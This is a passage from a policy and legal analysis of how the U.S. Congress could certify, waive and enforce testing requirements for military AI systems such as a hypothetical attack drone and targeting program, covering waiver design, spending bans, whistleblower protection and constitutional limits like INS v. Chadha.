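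Gillibrand's exception delays only the usual 15-day notice to Congress, and a senior official must still approve the system first. But the Senate text requires notice of the first deployment of a "category" of AI. If the Pentagon had already notified Congress about one targeting program, it could argue that System B belonged to the same category and needed no notice. The bill also requires testing only "as appropriate to the application", which lets the approving official shorten the tests without calling it a waiver.

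A new law can also unintentionally leave an existing waiver in place. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate committee's version of the 2027 defense bill does not directly address the directive's existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could keep using it. A certification law should explicitly repeal or replace that power. President Trump's June memorandum on AI shows that a time limit is not a great burden. It limits waivers of its rule on terminating contracts to one year, as Small Wars Journal noted.

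### Emergency approval in medicine

The FDA can grant emergency use authorization, a middle course between full approval and none. Congress created it for military emergencies in the 2003 defense authorization debate and extended it to civilians in 2004. The FDA first used it in 2005, for an anthrax vaccine for troops.

Under the law, the Secretary of Defense can determine that there is a military emergency, and the health secretary then declares that it justifies emergency authorizations. The FDA still judges each product and must find that it may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA can attach conditions, such as reporting side effects, and must revisit the authorization as evidence arrives.

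The FDA can grant emergency authorization quickly. Pfizer applied for authorization of its COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, with results from a trial of about 44,000 people, and received it three weeks later. Full approval took until the following August. The FDA can also reverse itself. It authorized hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients on March 28, 2020, and revoked the authorization on June 15, after evidence showed that the drug was unlikely to work.

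Relying on sellers to check their own products proved much less safe than a quick review of limited evidence. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without authorization if they had validated the tests themselves. Inaccurate tests spread, and in May the agency began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorization.

Emergency authorizations can also last a long time. Congress originally made the underlying declarations expire after a year unless the government renewed them, but it dropped that limit in 2013. Some COVID-19 products kept their emergency status after the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

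For weapons, the most useful idea is to have the Secretary of Defense judge how badly a unit needs System A and the certifier judge what the tests have shown, since each knows that subject best. The comparison with emergency treatment fails on consent, because a patient can usually refuse the treatment, but a farmer driving near System A cannot refuse the risk.

### The Pentagon's urgent-needs process

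The military has its own fast route for closing gaps that endanger lives or a current operation. A commander reports the gap, the Joint Staff checks the request, and the Pentagon tries to field a solution within two years. About a year after fielding, officials are supposed to decide whether to drop the system, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a regular program.

In a 2002 law on rapid fielding, Congress let the Secretary set aside many testing and purchasing rules but kept some minimum requirements. The military still had to assess the equipment under procedures set by the operational test director and report any known faults to the official deciding whether to deploy it. The process could not make a fault the determining factor, so the official could still decide that faulty equipment was better than none. If the military fielded equipment before operational testing was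 complete, the director was entitled to data on how it performed.

This is a sensible model for a waiver because it shortens the tests without hiding the results. It would work less well for targeting errors, because troops usually notice quickly when a vehicle breaks down but may never learn that a drone attacked the wrong truck.

### A specimen waiver for System A

Suppose an armored attack is likely within weeks, the enemy is jamming radio links, and System A has finished only part of its testing. The Secretary might sign a waiver like the following one, in which the numbers are illustrative.

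1. **System.** This waiver covers 300 System A drones running one named software version. An update outside the approved change plan ends it.
2. **Need.** One named brigade faces an armored attack, and no certified weapon can reach it in time to do the same job.
3. **Requirements waived.** The brigade may use the drone before testers complete the full 299 trials.
4. **Requirements kept.** Lawyers have completed the final legal review. The drone has completed 59 live flights without a failure, and its circuit for disarming outside the assigned area works.
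5. **Limits.** Crews may use the drone only in the marked desert area, away from towns.
6. **Certifier's opinion.** The certifier had 72 hours to comment. Its opinion is attached, including any objection.
7. **Notice.** The defense committees will receive this waiver and the test results within 48 hours.
8. **Evidence.** The brigade will send the certifier a record of every attack. Full testing will begin within 14 days.
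9. **Suspension.** The certifier may suspend use if the drone repeatedly attacks the wrong kind of object. Only the Secretary may lift the suspension, in writing.
10. **End.** The waiver expires after 120 days. The Secretary may renew it once, for another 120 days, if full testing is under way. The limit of 300 drones covers both periods.

The fourth term keeps the delay short, since testers could fly 59 trials in two days. That is enough to rule out a 5% failure rate, but a drone that fails 3% of the time would still pass about 17% of the time. Because the waiver carries this risk, its other terms limit where and how often the brigade can use the drone.

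### How renewals defeat the rule

Suppose the law said only that the Secretary may waive certification for 180 days because of urgent military need, and may renew the waiver. The brigade gets its 300 drones and uses them well. By the time the waiver expires, the brigade has sent its older missiles to another unit. Ending the waiver would leave it without a weapon against tanks, so the need is more urgent than it was at the start, and the Secretary renews the waiver.

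Other brigades ask for the drone, and the contractor moves its engineers from testing to production. After five renewals, System A has been in use for almost three years without a certificate. Officials renewed the waiver each time because withdrawing the drone looked more dangerous than keeping it in use, though no one decided to exempt it permanently.

If the Army used 300 drones in the first period and 1,000 in each of the next five, a 3% failure rate would mean about 159 wrong attacks. Under the specimen waiver, the expected number would be nine. The full tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because a drone that fails 3% of the time has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

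Most of that difference comes from the limit on the number of drones. An expiry date alone would not prevent a very large attack in the first month. For System B, which is not used up by operating, a cap on daily nominations would serve the same purpose as the limit on drones.

A drafter also needs to stop the Pentagon from using a new waiver to get around the limits on an old one. A contractor could change the drone's camera and call it System A2, or the Army could request a first waiver for a second brigade. The limits on time and quantity should apply to a system and all its close variants together, across the whole department. The Secretary should also have to show that the military did not create the need by giving up a certified alternative while the waiver was in force.

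After 240 days, the Pentagon would need either a certificate or a new law from Congress. That period leaves time for the full trials and, if the drone failed them, for repairs and a second attempt.

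## Enforcing the requirement within constitutional limits

Suppose System A, the attack drone, still has no certificate when the 240 days run out, and the Army leaves the drones with the brigade. The U.S. Senate text of the Coons-Reed bill requires the Secretary to make sure that systems pass review, but it sets no specific consequence, such as a spending ban or a penalty, if they don't. It does require a report every January 31 until 2037 on "the administration of this section", without listing what the report must cover. If the violation began in February, Congress might not hear about it for eleven months, and then only if the Secretary chose to mention it.

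Congress can enforce the requirement by cutting off money, imposing delays and making violations harder to hide, but it cannot seize the drones itself. Defense law offers examples of all three methods.

### Cutting off the money

A spending ban is the strongest of these tools because officials may spend only what Congress has appropriated. For System A, it might read:

> The Secretary may not use any funds to field, operate or maintain a covered system unless a certificate is in effect for that system and use. This section does not prohibit testing or storing a system, or withdrawing it from a unit.

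The clause has to include "operate" because a ban that covered only purchases would let the brigade keep using drones the Army already owned. Without the second sentence, the Army might be unable to pay for taking the drones back.

Congress used this tool in 1983, when it barred the Air Force from testing an antisatellite missile on a target in space until the President certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. President Reagan certified this in August 1985, and the next month the missile destroyed an old American satellite. That December Congress banned such tests for as long as the Soviet Union held none of its own. The Air Force obeyed, and the Pentagon canceled the program in 1988. The second ban worked because the President could not lift it himself, whereas the first only delayed the test because it depended on a certificate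 from the official who wanted the test.

Congress still writes bans of this kind. Section 238 of the negotiated 2027 defense bill, according to the House text, would prohibit trainee pilots from operating the T-7, a new training jet, "pending testing and corrective actions". A section of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would withhold money until an "independent analysis" of space-based missile defense is complete.

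An official who knowingly breaks a spending ban also risks up to two years in prison under the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending money that Congress has not made available, although prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under it. A drafter should repeat the ban in the yearly appropriations act, because breaking a condition there most clearly violates the Antideficiency Act.

### Making the Pentagon wait

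A less restrictive rule requires an agency to tell Congress what it plans and then wait a set time before acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) finds little constitutional difficulty with a fixed wait. But drafters need to specify how to count the days. If the Pentagon sent a 30-day notice about System A at the start of the August recess, the wait could end before members returned to Washington. Counting only days when Congress is in session would prevent that.

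The wait gives Congress time to pass a law blocking the system, but the President can veto that law. Federal law generally requires 30 days' notice to Congress before large arms sales. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and skipped the wait for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. Congress passed three resolutions to block sales, the President vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. For System A, a waiting period would mostly give the committees a chance to ask questions and bargain. Congress could use it to stop the drone only if two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto or the President gave way.

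### Withholding travel money

Congress can also limit officials' travel until a requirement is met. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a section of the Senate bill that would limit the Army secretary's travel until the Army certifies that the executives who manage its weapons portfolios are qualified acquisition officials. Another section would limit travel funds until the Secretary of Defense reports on how the department buys software.

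The 2026 defense authorization act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, along with some overdue reports. The day before the President signed the act, committee members watched the full video of the most disputed strike. The travel limit may have helped, but members were also pressing Hegseth in hearings and in public, so it is hard to say how much.

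Travel limits are better suited to obtaining a missing document than to stopping the use of a dangerous weapon, because a Secretary who badly wants System A in combat may accept fewer trips. Congress should also choose carefully whose travel to limit. Two sections of the Senate bill would limit the travel of the research under secretary, who would do the certifying under the Coons-Reed bill and whose staff would need to visit test ranges.

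### Auditors and whistleblowers

None of these measures works if Congress doesn't know that a unit has an uncertified system. In the simplest audit, GAO, the congressional auditor, would compare the certifier's records with a list of the AI systems that units hold. This would require little knowledge of AI and would reveal the brigade's drones.

GAO can also rule on whether spending was legal. In 2014 the Pentagon sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the notice rule and the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400 on the transfer. The administration replied that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl and interfered with the President's constitutional duties. Nobody faced charges, and any punishment was up to Congress.

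The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can often get records faster than GAO, but the President can dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the incumbent and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. GAO should therefore do the yearly comparison, and the inspector general should investigate particular complaints.

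Auditors may also miss a rigged test that the people present would notice. In the 1980s Colonel James Burton of the Air Force objected that the Army was testing its new Bradley armored vehicle in ways that hid how badly it would burn. The Army had, for example, filled the fuel tanks with water. Burton's superiors tried to transfer him to Alaska, and members of Congress intervened. The Army eventually ran more realistic tests and changed the vehicle, and in 1986 Congress made realistic live-fire testing a legal requirement. Burton retired that year under pressure, the kind of treatment that leads insiders to stay silent.

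Schiff's bill would protect people who report AI misuse, safety concerns or civil liberties violations, and would create confidential and anonymous channels for them, according to MeriTalk. Drafters should name the certifier as a lawful recipient of classified complaints, so that testers know whom they can tell. They also need to address security clearances, because an engineer without one cannot work on System A. Federal law already forbids officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for whistleblowing, but judges rarely second-guess clearance decisions. Congress could require someone outside the engineer's chain of command to approve any suspension that follows a complaint.

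### Public reports and classified annexes

A statutory duty to publish can survive a change of policy, but it does not ensure that the reports are accurate. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish a yearly count of civilians killed in strikes outside war zones, and President Trump revoked that order in 2019. Congress had separately required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties in its own operations, and the Pentagon kept publishing that report. Some editions came months late, and the reported totals were far below the counts of outside groups.

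Much of the evidence about a weapon has to stay secret, so the usual solution is an unclassified report with a classified annex, which members of the defense committees and their cleared staff read in secure rooms. The existing notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 works this way. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the notice itself must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may put further details in an annex.

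For System A, the public could learn from the unclassified part that the certifier had objected, who overruled the objection and when the permission expires. The annex would contain the failure rate in each condition and the pattern that fools the camera. The statute should list what belongs in the unclassified part, because officials could otherwise move anything embarrassing into the annex.

For the most sensitive special access programs, the Secretary can limit reports to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, eight people in all. Members also do not always read the classified material available to them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the main classified intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons before the 2002 vote for war. A one-page cover sheet that lists each unmet requirement would probably help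 more than a longer annex.

### Why courts would probably stay out

A court could in principle order the Army to withdraw System A, but someone would first have to show that the violation had caused them a concrete injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over an action that weakens their institution. A whole chamber has a somewhat better claim when the executive spends money against its will. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over spending on a border wall, but the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the case had become moot. Congress can pass a law authorizing itself to sue, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would still have to show an injury.

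The people the drone might harm face other barriers to suing. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it would have had to second-guess a military decision. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service.

A rival contractor might be better able to enforce the requirement. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to GAO, and the contracting agency must usually pause the contract while GAO considers the case. If a certification law made a certificate a condition of any production contract, the maker of a certified drone could protest an award for an uncertified System A. The Pentagon could proceed anyway for urgent reasons, and GAO can only recommend a remedy. GAO also has little power to review the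 flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Even so, the right to protest would give a company with money and lawyers a reason to watch for violations.

### The President's constitutional objection

The Pentagon might say that it ignored the certification rule because the rule is unconstitutional. The argument for Congress has four steps:

1. The Constitution empowers Congress to raise armies, provide a navy and make rules for both, and it forbids spending without an appropriation.
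2. Congress therefore does not have to give the military any particular weapon.
3. If it can refuse to supply a weapon, it can supply one on the condition that the weapon first pass a test.
4. A certificate is a condition of this kind. It applies before the weapon reaches a unit, and the President still decides where to send the unit and whom it fights.

The President's lawyers would probably accept the first two steps and challenge the third. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, so Congress may not use a funding condition to take command away from him. For example, it can refuse to fund an army, but it could not fund one on the condition that a senator command it. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote, in a separate opinion that three other justices joined, that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Choosing which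 weapons to use in a battle looks like part of conducting a campaign. The lawyers could also challenge the fourth step, because a certificate that limits System A to open desert still restricts commanders after the fighting starts.

The precedents mostly favor Congress, although the Supreme Court appears never to have decided whether Congress may forbid the use of a weapon the military already owns. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's administration ordered captains to seize ships coming from French ports too, and the Court held a captain liable for obeying. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the President's power is at its lowest when he defies Congress. He added that Congress's rules for the armed forces may "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions".

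The word "unknown" is a fair description of the law. A rule is safer the earlier it applies and the less it depends on a particular operation:

| Rule | What it controls | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| No unit may receive System A without a certificate | Equipment, before any operation | Low |
| The Army must lock the drone's unsupervised mode before delivery | Design | Low |
| Crews may use the drone only in the conditions tested | Use, by a general rule | Moderate |
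| Officers must spend four minutes on each target that System B nominates | The pace of targeting | Moderate to high |
| The brigade may not use System A in this month's offensive | One campaign | High |

A drafter who wants a restriction to last should therefore build it into the system where possible. System B, the targeting software, could enforce its limit by showing an officer no more than 15 nominations an hour. That would still affect the pace of a campaign, but Congress would be specifying a product rather than giving orders to an officer.

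The President's constitutional claim would be strongest if an enemy attacked a base suddenly and the only drones in reach had no certificate. If the certifying board's veto were final, a court or the President's own lawyers might declare the rule invalid in that case and perhaps in others. Letting the President overrule the board by signed order would be safer. The order would have to name the system and the operation, go to the defense committees within 48 hours and expire after 120 days. An override would also be more transparent, since a President who can dismiss the board's members can already defeat a veto indirectly.

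### *INS v. Chadha* and the 30-day clause

Congress once had an easier way to control such decisions. Starting in 1932, it wrote hundreds of "legislative vetoes" into law, which let one chamber, both chambers, or a single committee cancel an executive decision without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ended their legal force in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge found that he met the legal conditions for staying, but the law let either chamber of Congress overturn that decision, and the House did so by a simple resolution. The Court reasoned that the resolution was a legislative act because it changed the rights of someone outside Congress. Under the Constitution, a legislative act must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. The House had acted alone, so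 its resolution had no effect.

Coons and Reed's 30-day clause has the same defect. It would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, such as System A after its radio link fails, if the Secretary gives notice that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. But any one of the four defense committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days of the notice. The Senate Armed Services Committee has 27 members, so as few as 14 senators could block the weapon.

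An objection could be unconstitutional even if it only leaves the weapon under the ordinary rules. The House's vote in Chadha's case only restored the ordinary rule that he had to leave, and the Court still struck it down. The exemption would free the weapon from the bill's monitoring duties and from the review every three years, so by objecting, a single committee would be deciding whether those duties applied to the Secretary.

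The effect of a court striking the clause is less clear. The ruling could leave either almost no restriction on the weapon or something close to a ban, because the bill has no severability clause specifying how much of the law would survive. Courts have usually removed only the veto. Here the 30-day wait appears only in the sentence that creates the veto, so both could disappear, and the Secretary could use the weapon immediately after sending the notice. If judges instead struck the whole exception, the weapon would fall under the bill's general duty to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons, which an unmonitored weapon could hardly meet.

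The clause might still work informally. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that counted nearly 1,000 new legislative vetoes between the *Chadha* decision and the end of 2013. Agencies often respect them because the same committees control their budgets, but they tend not to when an administration cares most about the outcome. In March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion toward a border wall even though House committees had refused their customary approval.

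Arms Control Today reported that the Senate committee's text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, so a drafter should check whether the negotiated act kept the clause. A lawful replacement would require the Secretary to wait 30 days of session after the notice and would give no committee the power to object. If Congress wants the power to refuse, it should forbid the weapon and require a joint resolution to permit it, as Gillibrand's bill does. Some lawyers argue that even an approval requirement works as a one-chamber veto if Congress attaches it to a power the executive already holds. That argument is much weaker if Congress starts with a ban, because the executive is then asking for a power it lacks.

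The same cases affect where Congress can put an advisory board whose review holds up fielding. A hold by a board in the executive branch raises no *Chadha* problem, but one by a board in the legislative branch would be harder to defend. Two appeals courts have upheld the pause during GAO contract protests, partly because it is short and the agency can override it. Another struck down a congressional board that could, at its own discretion, impose delays on airport projects that the airport authority could not override. A hold on System A should therefore begin automatically when the Pentagon submits its evidence, end on a fixed date and allow an emergency override.

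### Asking Congress to approve each system

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress itself approve the government's riskiest uses of AI. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" and forbid AI in them by default. The President would then submit a detailed plan for a particular system, including its safeguards, users, test results and permitted modifications. Congress would approve or amend the plan by ordinary legislation, and because each approval would be a law, it would not conflict with *Chadha*.

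He worries mainly about the use of AI at home. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but a government could build an AI system that always obeys, and a single system might replace a whole department. His suggested list of uses, which he leaves open, includes criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the United States, but not targeting abroad. He would also have some classes of AI approved in advance, perhaps including narrow systems. System A's small recognition model is narrow, so the drone might never reach Congress under his plan even though it kills people. His plan judges danger by the threat to the constitutional order, which is a poor test of whether a weapon will hit the wrong truck.

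The proposal improves on the 2026 bills in two ways. It would let agencies develop and test systems before approval, whereas Gillibrand's ban also covers development. It would also impose civil and criminal penalties on federal employees who willfully violate the requirement and on vendors who willfully help them. A vendor that could be prosecuted for supporting an uncertified System A would have a strong reason to ask for the certificate first.

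O'Keefe concedes that the strongest objection is that Congress itself is gridlocked and short of technical staff. He proposes a new research office with cleared experts for each party and secure computers for examining classified systems. The office would help members understand a system, but it would not give them more time. Gillibrand's fast track allows up to 10 hours of Senate debate on each autonomous weapon. If the military proposed 40 in a year and the Senate used all the time allowed, the debates would take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour days. Renewals after three years would add more. Most approvals would probably end up in the yearly defense act, where few members would look at them separately.

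Congress is better suited to deciding which kinds of weapon the country should have. It could vote once on whether any drone may attack people, rather than vehicles, without supervision, and leave the certifier to judge whether a particular drone meets the conditions. O'Keefe also suggests that breaking a required safeguard should void the approval in risky cases. If Congress combined that rule with a spending ban, the brigade would lose its funding to operate System A as soon as the Army unlocked the unsupervised mode.
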